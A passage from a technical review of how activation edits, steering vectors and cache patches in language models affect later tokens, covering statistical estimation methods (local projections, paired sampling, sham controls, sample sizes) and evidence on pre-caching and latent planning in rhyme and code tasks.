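V ← V + c₂ × (average value difference).

The differences came from pairs of prompts, one with step-by-step reasoning in its worked examples and one without. After this single edit, the models wrote much longer answers. The average length rose from 122 to 291 tokens for Llama-3.2-1B and from 108 to 329 for Phi-4-mini. Accuracy improved on many of the tests but fell on some.

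The model has already finished computing at the position where the cache is edited, so the edit can first take effect only when later positions attend to it. The experiment therefore shows that stored states influence the start of the answer, but not that they are still needed later. With vectors taken from different styles of reasoning, a small model began its answers with "Step 1:" or "Just like", and such an opening could maintain the style without further influence from the cache. Belitsky and colleagues measured accuracy, length and style in free generation and did not include a comparison with the text held fixed.

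In either experiment, one more pass per answer could separate the influence of stored states from that of written text. The researchers would run the unedited model over the text from the edited run and check whether the model still assigned a high probability to the boxed answer or the next reasoning step. If it did, the text alone would be enough to carry the influence.

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) instead repeated the edit throughout the answer. Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with "Wait" to check their work, and Vitenko built a vector that discourages this and added it to the model's internal states at paragraph breaks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it shortened the answers of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 45.8 per cent and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. The steering may work mainly by changing how the next paragraph begins, after which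 the model follows its own text, but measuring the length and accuracy of freely written answers can't confirm this. In Berg and Kaiser's design, by contrast, the text was fixed and did not systematically favour the steered zone, so only the cache could bias the choice towards it.

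## Estimating the curve for a language model: bias, noise and sample size

Most of these experiments measure an edit's effect at a single point, such as the end of a line or the final answer. To measure the whole response curve, experimenters face the same choice as economists: they can fit a separate regression at each horizon or fit one model and iterate it forward. The case for separate regressions is stronger for language models, because attention can carry an effect across hundreds of tokens in one step, which an iterated model with only a few lags can't represent. If the estimates are too noisy, experimenters can run the language model again to collect more data.

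### Influence that skips the tokens in between

A VAR works well when each period mainly affects the next few. In a transformer, an attention head at the end of a line can read the state at the line break directly, even if no token in between carries the information. A VAR with too few lags has no coefficient for this link, so, as in the six-step example, its estimated response could be near zero at the horizon where a stored rhyme takes effect.

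Adding lags quickly makes the model very large. The main model that Song and colleagues fitted to Pythia-160M has 3,072 features and 20 lags, so it has 3,072² × 20, or about 189 million, lag coefficients. With 500 lags, it would have 4.7 billion. Yet distant lags matter even for ordinary phrases. Song and colleagues found that lags from across the 20-token window contributed to the link from nationality words such as "Japanese" to the nouns that follow them, so a model with one or two lags would have missed much of it.

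The choice of tokens is another obstacle to iteration. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, added tiny random changes to a prompt's embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and compared the resulting runs. In about 90 per cent of pairs, the two runs first produced identical tokens, while the gap between their hidden states stayed small or shrank. Then one token differed and the gap jumped. A linear model fitted to the first phase would predict that the disturbance dies out. Jaca and colleagues also conclude that the newest token's hidden state is not enough to describe the model's dynamics, because the next step depends on the whole context. This is another reason a VAR fitted to one state per token would need long lags.

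### Bias and variance when runs are cheap

Economists accept some bias from short VARs to reduce variance, because they have only one history and can get more data only by waiting. Repeating an experiment on a language model reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged, so there is less reason to accept the bias as the number of runs grows.

Suppose an iterated model has a bias of b at some horizon and a standard error 0.4 times that of the separate estimate, the typical ratio at longer horizons in the applications that Montiel Olea and colleagues re-estimated. With n edited and n unedited runs, and an outcome with variance σ², the mean squared errors are

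separate estimate: 2σ²/n
iterated model: b² + 0.16 × 2σ²/n.

The separate estimate is better once n, the number of runs in each group, exceeds 0.84 × 2σ²/b². For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate near 50 per cent, σ² is 0.25. If the bias b is 2 percentage points, the threshold is 1,050 runs in each group, which is easy to reach with couplets.

Repeated runs also remove the short-sample bias that affects persistent series, because each run is a new history and is never used as the baseline for its own later values.

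### Where a smoothed or iterated model still helps

This argument is weaker for long generations. One set of 789 steered answers that Vitenko analysed averaged about 2,450 tokens per answer. At that length, generating 10,000 answers with an edit and 10,000 without would take 49 million tokens, compared with roughly 200,000 for the same number of second lines of couplets. When a researcher can do only a few dozen runs, a somewhat biased estimate may be more useful than a very noisy one.

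A curve with hundreds of horizons also tends to look jagged when each point is estimated separately. Penalised local projections smooth the curve, which is reasonable if the researcher expects a gradual decline, such as the fading influence of a prompt. They are a poor choice for a stored rhyme because they would flatten its late peak. As a compromise, the researcher can smooth the curve between events and leave the event itself, here the last word of the line, unsmoothed.

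Comparisons across layers favour iteration more strongly, because layers act one step at a time. Once the model has processed the earlier tokens, an edit to the newest token's state can reach later layers only through that token's state at each layer in between. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) treats depth as time and fits a small linear model to the last token's state. Jaca and colleagues provide some support for linearity in the middle layers, where the size of a small disturbance grew almost exactly in proportion to its initial size, with a fitted exponent of 0.993. A researcher could use a linear model of this kind to help select a few promising layers, then estimate the response over tokens separately for each.

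An iterated model can also help with the separate estimates. The researcher can use it to predict the outcome from information available before the edit, then include that prediction as a control variable. This reduces the noise if the prediction is good and does little harm if it is poor, because the edit is random and therefore unrelated to the prediction.

### No direct precedent

Nobody appears to have published impulse responses from a structural VAR fitted to model activations, or used local projections to trace how editing a hidden state affects later text. The case for separate regressions therefore rests on econometric theory and the design of transformers, and has not been tested by comparing the two estimators on a real language model.

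Several studies come close. Song and colleagues fit the right kind of model but report its coefficients instead of iterating it forward. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) learns one timescale for each feature, which describes how long the feature lasts but can't represent an effect that vanishes and then returns. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) borrows methods from the study of brain waves. It records 128 numbers at each of 256 generated tokens and subtracts each series' average over time, which would hide a constant, lasting effect.

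The brain-wave study also tests whether altering a model's top four layers changes lower ones. Since information never moves down through the layers, any such change must come through the words the model wrote.

Some experimenters have estimated points on a response curve without using the term. Jacopin's effects at the first word of the line and at the rhyme, for example, are each a difference between two averages at one horizon, which is a local projection in its simplest form. The procedure below extends it to a full curve:

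1. Choose the prompts and positions without looking at the outcomes, and draw the size and sign of each edit at random.
2. Run every prompt with and without the edit, using the same random numbers to sample the tokens.
3. Record a continuous outcome, such as a log-probability, as well as one that a reader would notice.
4. Average the differences separately at each horizon.
5. Repeat the experiment with a sham edit of equal size.
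6. Resample whole prompts to construct a band for the entire curve.

### Pairing runs through shared random numbers

When a model continues the same prompt with and without an edit, independent sampling soon makes the two continuations differ by chance. Using the same random numbers to sample both continuations removes much of this difference.

The usual method is Gumbel-max sampling. At each position, the sampler adds an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to every token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total, which selects each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) stores these random numbers and reuses them after changing the input. As long as the two texts agree, the second run picks a different token only if the changed probabilities give that token the highest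 total. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to draw random numbers consistent with a text that already exists. The method first draws the total for the token that appears in the text, then draws the other tokens' totals from distributions cut off at that value.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, used the same idea to compare different models. If Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes of the two runs, then

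Var(Y₁ − Y₀ with independent numbers) = Var(Y₁ − Y₀ with shared numbers) + 2Cov(Y₁, Y₀ with shared numbers).

Sharing therefore helps whenever the paired outcomes tend to rise and fall together. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and an edit raises the probability of the first from 0.5 to 0.6. With independent random numbers, the difference between the paired outcomes has a variance of 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49. With shared numbers, the choice changes in only 10 per cent of pairs, always towards the first token, and the variance is 0.09, so independent numbers would need more than five times as many pairs to give the same precision.

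Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared two Llama models on computer science questions and reached the same error with 40 per cent fewer samples. The reduction rose to 75 per cent for very similar models and vanished for very different ones. An edited model is still the same model, so its reduction should be near the top of this range, at least until the texts diverge. A short proof in *Cord* (2026), a paper on another type of language model, shows that sharing can't increase the variance when both runs receive edits drawn at random from the same distribution. This isn't guaranteed when a fixed edit is compared with no edit.

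Sharing doesn't change the average difference, because each run on its own still follows its usual distribution. But it changes any measure that depends on how the runs are paired, such as the fraction of pairs with different last words. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that it can change even a ranking of models, if the ranking is based on which answer wins each pair. Researchers who report such a measure have to say how they sampled the pairs.

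An edit of size zero tests the software, since it should reproduce the unedited text token for token. If it doesn't, the cause may be rounding. Jaca and colleagues note that graphics processors can give slightly different results depending on how they batch the work, and that these differences can change the text.

### Effects that don't change the answer

*When Every Choice Is Correct* shows how much it matters which outcome is measured. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B picks a number between 1 and 30, and editing one neuron just before the model answers changes its pick from 17 to 15. As the experimenters strengthened the edit, the log-odds of 17 over 15 fell gradually, but the answer changed abruptly, between 0.875 and 1 times the chosen strength.

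At full strength, the edit lowered the log-odds of 7 over 5 as the second digit from 0.39 to −0.03. With a different prompt and a 5 per cent stronger edit, the log-odds fell from 10.93 to 10.57, and the answer remained 17. The two shifts are similar (0.42 and 0.36), but only the first changed the answer, because that prompt started close to a tie. The edit reduced the log-odds of 17 over 15 in all 18 prompts tested, but changed the most likely answer in only one. Counting changed answers would mostly have measured how close each prompt was to a tie.

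Counting sampled answers is also inefficient. If 7 and 5 were the only possible second digits, the edit to the second prompt would have raised the probability of 5 from about 18 to 26 in a million. Detecting this change by sampling would take more than five million runs with the edit and as many without. With the text fixed, one pass with the edit and one without give both probabilities directly. The change is still too small for any reader to notice, so a study should report the effect on sampled answers as well as on probabilities.

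Features from a sparse autoencoder are less reliable as outcomes over long distances. Lubana and colleagues prove that the usual training objective implicitly treats features as independent over time and the number of active features as roughly constant. If a model's states contain more concepts as the text grows, the autoencoder may describe later states less well. A response measured with these features could then seem to fade even though the effect on the model persists.

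### Sham edits

A sham edit shows how the model responds to disturbance itself. Vitenko compared a steering vector with no steering and with a random vector of the same length, added at the same places. Repetition fell over the course of the steered answers but stayed flat with the random vector, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the fall.

It is hard to match a control edit to the main edit. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, replacing one control attention head moved the scores by less than 0.0001, but it also disturbed the model only about 4 per cent as much as replacing the head under study, so we can conclude little from its tiny effect. Another control is an edit to a second neuron, sized to change the hidden state as much as the main edit does. On average it raised the log-odds of 17 over 15 by 0.07, while the main edit lowered them by 0.28. Since even a matched control can have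 an effect of its own, several random ones give a better idea of the normal range.

When testing for rhyme, swapping the states of two lines that rhyme with each other is probably a better sham patch than inserting a random vector, because the swap disturbs topic and wording much as the real patch does.

### A band for the whole curve

An ordinary 95 per cent interval applies to one horizon. On a curve with 20 horizons, at least one interval would miss the true value in 64 per cent of experiments if the errors were independent. A researcher looking for a late peak will naturally notice the highest point, which is often the one most inflated by noise.

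A simultaneous band is designed to contain the entire curve 95 per cent of the time. To construct one, the researcher resamples the prompts many times, recalculates the curve and divides the deviation at each horizon by its standard error. The largest absolute value from each resample goes into a list. If c is the value that 95 per cent of the list falls below, the band is

estimate at k ± c × standard error at k.

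If the estimates at 20 horizons are independent, c is about 3.0 instead of 1.96. It is smaller when neighbouring estimates rise and fall together. Montiel Olea and colleagues leave these bands out of their primer and refer readers to a 2019 paper by two of them.

### Counting tokens or counting events

Counting horizons in tokens suits effects that decay gradually, but it can blur an effect tied to one word. Suppose an edit changes the rhyme in 60 per cent of lines and affects nothing else. The rhyme falls 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 tokens after the line break, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If we count tokens from the line break, the response at those positions is 0.06, 0.12, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.06, which looks like a weak and gradual effect. If we count backwards from the last word, the response is 0.6 at that word and zero before it.

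Positions before the edit need the same care. Ma and Rui number positions from the line break. The last word of the first line is at −1 in Qwen and Llama, but at −2 in Gemma, where the comma is a separate token. Comparing position −1 across all three families would have compared the last word in Qwen and Llama with the comma in Gemma.

In longer texts, paragraphs can also serve as landmarks. Vitenko grouped paragraphs by their place in the answer and counted how many began with an expression of doubt. Steering removed 99 to 100 per cent of the detected doubt in every group, up to the 50th paragraph. However, Vitenko added the vector at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer, so this flat line does not show the response to a single edit. That response curve would come from steering at one break and following the paragraphs after it.

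Aligning runs by event has a drawback, because the edit may change when the event happens. If steering towards "rabbit" makes lines longer, the third word from the end is further from the edit in steered runs than in unsteered ones. Line length should therefore be measured as a separate outcome. Runs that never finish the line should count as failures to rhyme. Dropping them would exclude runs for something the edit may have caused, as Jacopin did by excluding lines that contained "around".

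### How many runs, and how many prompts

Ma and Rui's main patching result, 63 of 100 rhymes redirected at layer 33 of Gemma-3-27B, shows why the number of completions can mislead. If the 100 completions were independent, the 95 per cent interval would be

0.63 ± 1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 / 100),

or 0.54 to 0.72. But they came from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each, and some pairs were much easier to redirect than others. Ma and Rui therefore resampled the pairs instead of the individual completions and obtained an interval of 0.48 to 0.78. Its width implies that the 100 completions carried about as much information as 40 independent ones.

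Even this interval is probably too narrow, because resampling tends to understate uncertainty when there are only five clusters. Applying the standard small-sample corrections to the published figures gives roughly 0.39 to 0.87. Layer 33 was also the best of 62 layers, so its rate may partly reflect luck. Choosing the layer on some prompts and measuring its effect on others would avoid this. Neither problem is large enough to explain the gap between this rate and the near-zero rates at the line break in other models.

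More completions per pair would not have helped much. The published interval suggests that true redirection rates vary between pairs with a standard deviation of about 0.14. With five pairs and unlimited completions, the margin of error would shrink only from 0.15 to about 0.12. Spreading the same 100 completions over 50 pairs would reduce it to about 0.10.

Tokens from one text also form a cluster. Ma and Rui's probes of general text have margins of error of about half a percentage point, calculated from some 21,000 tokens. Those tokens came from only 200 sequences, about 105 from each. If successes within a sequence had a correlation of just 0.05, the true margins would be about two and a half times as wide.

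Small effects need far more runs than most of these experiments used. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an experiment with independent runs needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

runs in each arm, meaning with the edit and without it. For a change from 50 to 52 per cent, n is about 9,800. A change to 55 per cent needs only about 1,560, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs.

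Shared random numbers can reduce these figures considerably. In a paired experiment, the number depends on the share of pairs in which the outcomes differ, q, and the formula becomes n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − δ²)/δ², where δ is the average change. For a change of 2 percentage points, the results are:

| Pairs with different outcomes | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 385 |
| 10 per cent | 1,950 |
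| 25 per cent | 4,900 |
| 50 per cent, as with independent runs | 9,800 |

The top row is the best case, in which the edit turns some failures into successes and never does the reverse. A short pilot study would show which row applies.

All these numbers are for an effect that is the same for every prompt. If the effect instead averaged 2 points with a standard deviation of 5 points between prompts, the experiment would need about 50 prompts, even with unlimited runs of each. Running both arms on every prompt removes differences in the baseline rate, but not differences in the effect.

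### When the texts diverge

Pairing loses its advantage at long horizons. Jaca and colleagues applied disturbances to a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that were only about the size of a rounding step in 16-bit arithmetic at typical activation values. The model ran at temperature zero, so its token choices were not random. Yet once the two chains of thought differed by one token, they usually diverged quickly until the distance between them stopped growing.

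A real edit and a sham edit may look equally influential after a few hundred tokens, because either is enough to change one word, and the distance between the texts then approaches the same ceiling.

When the outcome has a sign, such as whether the answer is correct, unrelated differences between paired runs cancel on average, so they add noise but not bias. Suppose each token has a 1 per cent chance of differing if all earlier tokens matched. About 10 per cent of pairs have separated after 10 tokens, 63 per cent after 100 and over 99 per cent after 500. If separated runs were completely unrelated, the noise after 500 tokens would be almost as large as with independent sampling. The sample size for a late horizon should therefore be calculated as if pairing gave no benefit.

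Jaca and colleagues suggest recording the first-divergence time, the number of tokens until two runs first differ. A paired experiment starts to become noisy at that point. If the real edit makes the runs diverge much sooner than several sham edits of the same size do, that is also evidence of influence.

They tested what carries the disturbance by limiting how far back the model could attend. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never separated. With very short windows, they separated almost at once. With intermediate windows, they never separated, because identical new tokens filled the window before the disturbance had changed a word. With long windows, they separated after a delay. An experimenter could adapt this test to find how long an edited state must remain readable to produce the later effect, by blocking attention to that state after a chosen number of tokens.

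The divergence isn't enough to support Jaca and colleagues' conclusion that models don't encode the distant future and instead determine it as they write. Two runs may produce differently worded proofs that reach the same planned result, and a disturbance may change the plan itself. Comparing the runs' final conclusions would be a better test.

### Testing the method on a known horizon

Nobody knows the true response curve of an ordinary language model, so a flat estimate could mean either that there is no effect or that the method is poor. Researchers should test an estimator on cases where they know the true curve before trusting it.

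One option is a network trained on a task with a simple internal logic. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) studies a network that keeps running totals while it reads a sequence of symbols. One total, Z, follows the rule

Zⱼ = Zⱼ₋₁ + Xⱼ₋₁vⱼ,

where X is another total and v depends on the current symbol. If X rises by δ at position 64 and nothing else changes, Z at a later position t should therefore change by δ × (v₆₅ + … + vₜ). This gives an exact curve for every sequence, including long flat stretches and reversals.

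The experiment edits the network at position 64, reads its prediction of Z at positions 64, 72, 96 and 100, and uses a random direction as a control. The response depends on the symbol at position 64, and the study does not claim that the edit changes only one total. Knowing the task therefore doesn't guarantee knowing what an edit to the network changes. The study also averages the four readings, which hides the shape of the curve.

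Cagnetta and Acevedo's artificial sentences raise the same issue. The span of each hidden variable is known exactly. The network's first two layers encoded the variables where the theory predicted, but deeper layers still encoded some of them after their spans had ended. An estimator that found a response after a span had ended could therefore be right about the network even if its result didn't match the tree. Wu and colleagues' synthetic task, which requires a model to prepare for a later token, is another possible test.

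A test should also be able to expose an estimator's weaknesses. Song and colleagues simulated data from the same linear equation that their estimator assumes, at first with a single lag. Success on such data shows that the software works when its assumptions hold, but not how it performs when attention skips over 20 tokens.

Planting a response in a real language model would be a more demanding test and would need no further training. In each run, the experimenter tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, adds a fixed amount to the score of a chosen word 20 tokens later. The true response is zero up to horizon 19, and the experimenter can calculate its exact size at horizon 20 from the model's probabilities. Separate regressions should find this jump, but a VAR with fewer than 20 lags should miss it. Repeating the experiment 1,000 times would also show whether the 95 per cent bands contain the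 planted curve, up to horizon 20, in about 950 repetitions.

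## When a lasting influence counts as planning

When an edit to a hidden state changes the output many tokens later, the edited feature may be a breadcrumb or a product of pre-caching. Or it may represent something the model is going to write and make the model more likely to choose words that lead to it. Wu and colleagues, who introduced the terms "breadcrumb" and "pre-caching", distinguish between those two by changing how a model learns.

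### Training that ignores later tokens

Training lowers a model's loss, which for language models is the cross-entropy of their next-token predictions. It does this by repeatedly adjusting the weights along the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. A transformer uses the same weights at every position. If θᵢ stands for the weights as used at position i and ℓⱼ for the loss at position j, the gradient is

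Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ.

The terms with i = j improve each position's own prediction. The off-diagonal terms, with j greater than i, change what the model computes at position i to improve its prediction at j, so they encourage pre-caching. Myopic training removes the off-diagonal terms, so later losses no longer influence how the model computes its earlier states. A myopic model can still read those states and benefit from breadcrumbs, which are features computed for the current prediction that also help later ones. The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus that of the best ordinary one.

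Wu and colleagues first tried this on a task designed to need pre-caching. At each position n, a two-layer transformer receives a random number xₙ and a coin toss zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It has to output

yₙ = zₙ[sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ)xₙ.

The value sin(10xₙ) is useless at position n but may be needed at any of the next ten positions. Computing ten sines at once in the last layer is hard, so it is better to compute each one when its number arrives. The table gives the losses divided by p. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26.

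| p | Chance that a given sine is never needed | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90 per cent | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35 per cent | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3 per cent | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

Ordinary training produced a good solution even when nine in ten of the sines would never be used. A linear probe could read sin(10xₙ) from the state after the first layer. This is unusually clear evidence for a probe result, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no correlation, so a linear probe could not have computed the sine itself from xₙ.

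On natural language, the gap between ordinary and myopic training was small. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens and obtained a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read other positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the reduction in loss from reading context. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a sequence, where earlier positions could have prepared little, and worse later on.

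In the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models do and that pre-caching becomes more important with scale. The evidence for the trend is weaker than the GPT-2 result because the Pythia runs started from models that had already had ordinary training, so part of the gap may reflect how much each model lost when the new training disrupted its existing features.

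Arithmetic needs more preparation than prose. After training on multiplication, an ordinary GPT-2 multiplied four-digit by eight-digit numbers correctly 99 per cent of the time, while a myopic one did so 26 per cent of the time. Padding the inputs with extra zeros improved the ordinary model's accuracy, apparently because it could use those positions to compute. The same padding cut the myopic model's accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers from 39 to 5 per cent.

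### What a small gap leaves open

A particular model may pre-cache even when the myopia gap is small. The gap compares the best that two kinds of training can achieve on a given architecture and dataset, and Wu and colleagues point out that little can be inferred from it about any one model. It equals how much later predictions worsen without pre-caching, minus how much present predictions improve. The gap is 0.02 whether those figures are 0.03 and 0.01 or 0.42 and 0.40, but in the second case the ordinary model is devoting a great deal of its capacity to later tokens.

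Wu and colleagues estimate a specific model's local myopia bonus by freezing the ordinary model and training a second model, which can read the first model's stored states, only to predict the next token. Any improvement over the first model shows how much its next-token prediction is worsened by computation that helps predict later tokens. For GPT-2 the improvement was 0.02, which they take as further support for the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

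However, this measure misses pre-caching that doesn't worsen the model's current predictions, as the sine task shows. The bonus can't exceed the ordinary model's loss, since loss can't be negative. At p = 0.3 the bonus is therefore at most 0.0030, while the measured gap is about 1.03. The model pre-caches all the time with almost no harm to its current predictions, because it has spare capacity. A low bonus in GPT-2 could have the same cause.

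Averaging also hides rare plans. If planning lowered the loss by 2 on one token in a hundred and had no effect on the others, it would add only 0.02 to the gap. GPT-2's gap of 0.12 could include an effect of that size. A better test of whether models plan rhymes would be to train an ordinary and a myopic model on poetry and compare their losses on rhyme words alone.

### Where unneeded features come from

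*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a source of features that the original distinction left out. For a given state, the paper splits the training signal into a direct part, which passes through that state to the next prediction, a pre-cached part, which passes through it to later predictions, and a shared part, which doesn't pass through it. The shared part matters because the model uses the same weights at every position. If a feature is useful at position 50, training may cause the model to compute it at position 10 too, where it serves no purpose.

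They measured the direct, pre-cached and shared parts in a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The model represents even squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. For those squares, the 95 per cent interval for the direct part's contribution was −4.69 to 2.74, so that contribution could be zero. The interval was 0.55 to 3.05 for the pre-cached part and 2.93 to 9.91 for the shared part. Most of the model's apparently forward-looking representation of these squares may therefore be a side effect of reusing weights.

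Their experiments also show that a large myopia gap is poor evidence of planning. In one toy task, the model has to find which token most often follows "A". The first layer marks each position whose preceding token was "A", and the second layer collects the marked tokens. The mark only becomes useful later, so it is a pre-cached feature, and myopic models could not learn the task. But the mark records a fact about earlier text and doesn't represent any word the model is going to write.

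On short excerpts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, Rofin and colleagues obtained a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. This gap of 0.76 is six times the gap for GPT-2, even though the models were tiny, which is hard to reconcile with a gap that grows with scale. A difference in method may explain much of the discrepancy. Wu and colleagues let the later position's loss train the weights that turn earlier states into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient after the keys and values, which would also prevent a model from learning to make earlier tokens easy to find. If so, the two gaps measure different things, and only the smaller GPT-2 gap isolates what the model stores in its states.

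For a finished model, Rofin and colleagues propose a ratio that connects directly to the response curve. They remove a feature at position i, hold the text fixed, and compute

Q = (sum of the changes at all later predictions) / (change at the next prediction),

with each change measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A high Q suggests pre-caching. Among the features of Gemma 2 2B, those related to code and other formal text were more likely to have a very high or very low Q. But Q adds up the whole curve, so it can't separate a long tail from a late peak. A feature that changes the next prediction by 0.1 and each of the following 500 by 0.001 has a Q of 5. So does one that changes the next prediction by 0.1, does nothing for a while and then changes a single rhyme word by 0.5.

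Rofin and colleagues used the ratio to study which features allow probes to predict tokens up to five positions ahead. If pre-caching were responsible, the probes should rely on features with a high Q. Instead, reliance on a feature was negatively correlated with its Q, so the probes relied more on features that mainly serve the next token. This supports breadcrumbs as the explanation for lookahead in general text. The result has less bearing on couplets, because a predictor fitted to all kinds of tokens would gain little from using a feature that matters only at the end of a line of verse.

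### Working back from a goal

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning by what a representation does, regardless of its origin. Their forward condition is that the representation causes the model to write a particular word or concept at least two tokens later. Their backward condition is that it also causes the model to write a context that suits that word or concept.

They tested this on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, a model predicts the next word after a description such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate the noun to choose the article. All the models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but the two smallest never wrote "an". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" more than 80 per cent of the time when it was required.

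The successful model had features for "accountant" before it wrote the article, and these activated other features that promote "an". Setting the noun features to zero made the correct article less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely, but both edits had an effect almost only when the correct article was "an". A plausible reason is that a model can write "a" by default and needs information about the noun only to produce the rarer "an".

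A sceptic could object that "an accountant" is a single unit for the model, or that the "accountant" feature resembles the output direction for "an". Hanna and Ameisen froze all other features so that the noun features could affect the output only directly, and the effects became much weaker, which counts against the second objection. Qwen-3 also chooses correctly between "is" and "are" in sentences like "Now there is 1", which answers the first objection because this is not a fixed phrase. Small models write "there are 1 dog", so they get the arithmetic right but fail to plan. The models did worse at choosing between "el" and "la" in Spanish, where few planning features were active.

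When writing couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent if matching vowels were enough. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another sound. The model then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which meets the forward condition. The edit also changed the words leading up to the rhyme more than random sampling did.

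Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the new words suited the new rhyme by removing the last word from each line and having the steered model complete both the original and the altered version. It produced the new rhyme equally often after either. The altered words led up to the new rhyme no better than the original ones, so the influence lasts a whole line but still fails the backward condition.

Maar and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about models that included the same family, probably because they used a different test. Their models had to finish the second line without steering, whereas Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering on. Because the steering supplied the rhyme whatever the words were, a modest contribution from the words would be hard to see. Since a shared subject could explain Maar and colleagues' result, neither study settles whether Qwen-3 chooses words for the sake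 of the rhyme.

A few couplets contained something closer to a plan. For instance, the largest model sometimes had a feature for "night" active before it wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features while the models continued unrelated children's stories. In one case "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night", and in another a character "had a recurring dream". They counted an output as a success if it contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted its context to the word. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 per cent of outputs succeeded. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that these features may only promote common phrases that end in the word.

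They also repeated the animal experiment from Dong and colleagues' study of response planning. Probes of the model's state at the end of a prompt could often predict which animal the story would introduce. Replacing that state in every layer with the state from another prompt produced the other prompt's animal less than 10 per cent of the time. The model could still draw on the rest of the original prompt, which may have hidden some of the effect. Almost any animal could replace the fox in "a small, curious fox", which is another reason to doubt that the model was planning.

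Hanna and Ameisen offer a plausible explanation for why planning is so limited. During ordinary training the model reads correct text, so even if it fails to prepare for "accountant", the text supplies "an" anyway. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs must continue from whatever it wrote, including a badly chosen "a". If this is right, reasoning models trained heavily with reinforcement learning may plan more than models of the same size trained only on existing text.

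### Planning and improvising in the same model

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, by Nainani, Watts and colleagues, turns the same intuition into a procedure that can run over many outputs. It looks for a feature that passes two tests:

- Future-token encoding: the feature's direction, read through the model's output matrix, ranks a token the model will write later among its top candidates.
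- Precursor influence: suppressing the feature changes the next token and at least one token between it and the later one, and the later token disappears from the output.

Nainani and colleagues call a case improvisation if a feature encodes the later token but affects the text only just before that token appears. They leave a case undecided if the later token already occurs in the prompt or if suppressing the feature turns the output into nonsense.

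Given the line about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed both tests. Features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, and the earlier words seem to have come from local cues of sound and theme. One couplet is weak evidence, and the first test can detect only plans for a particular token, so it would miss a plan for a sound without a specific word. Still, the model probably didn't plan this rhyme, because Jacopin's edits at the line break didn't change the rhyme in the same model either.

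Results on programming problems were more varied. Of the 60 problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma solved, the procedure classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unlabelled. In one planning case, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. It wrote the list's name, a comma, and then an instruction to sort by element 1 (programmers count from 0). The comma was needed only to introduce that instruction, and a feature for "1" was already active before the comma. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead of adding the comma, so it sorted the list incorrectly.

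Within a single problem, the model could plan one token and improvise the next. The base version of Gemma, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. If its six failures had been distributed at random among the 24 problems, all six would have been on planning problems about once in 80 times. The planning problems may be harder, though. The base model sometimes planned badly. In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, it had features for the "2" in the correct formula and for a minus sign that led to a wrong one. Suppressing the minus sign made it write the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice among plans more than it creates the ability to plan.

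The precursor influence criterion is easier to satisfy than it may appear. Once the next token changes, everything after it may change too, and the later token can disappear for that reason alone. Repeating the procedure while suppressing unrelated features just as strongly would show how often this happens.

### Where the definitions disagree

| Feature | Changes a later output | Helps choose the next token | Makes the words in between suit that output |
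|---|---|---|---|
| sin(10xₙ) in the sine task | Yes | No | No |
| "Austin" at "Texas", as imagined by Hanna and Ameisen | Yes | No | No |
| "accountant" before the article | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rhyme sound in Qwen-3 14B | Yes | Unclear | No clear effect |
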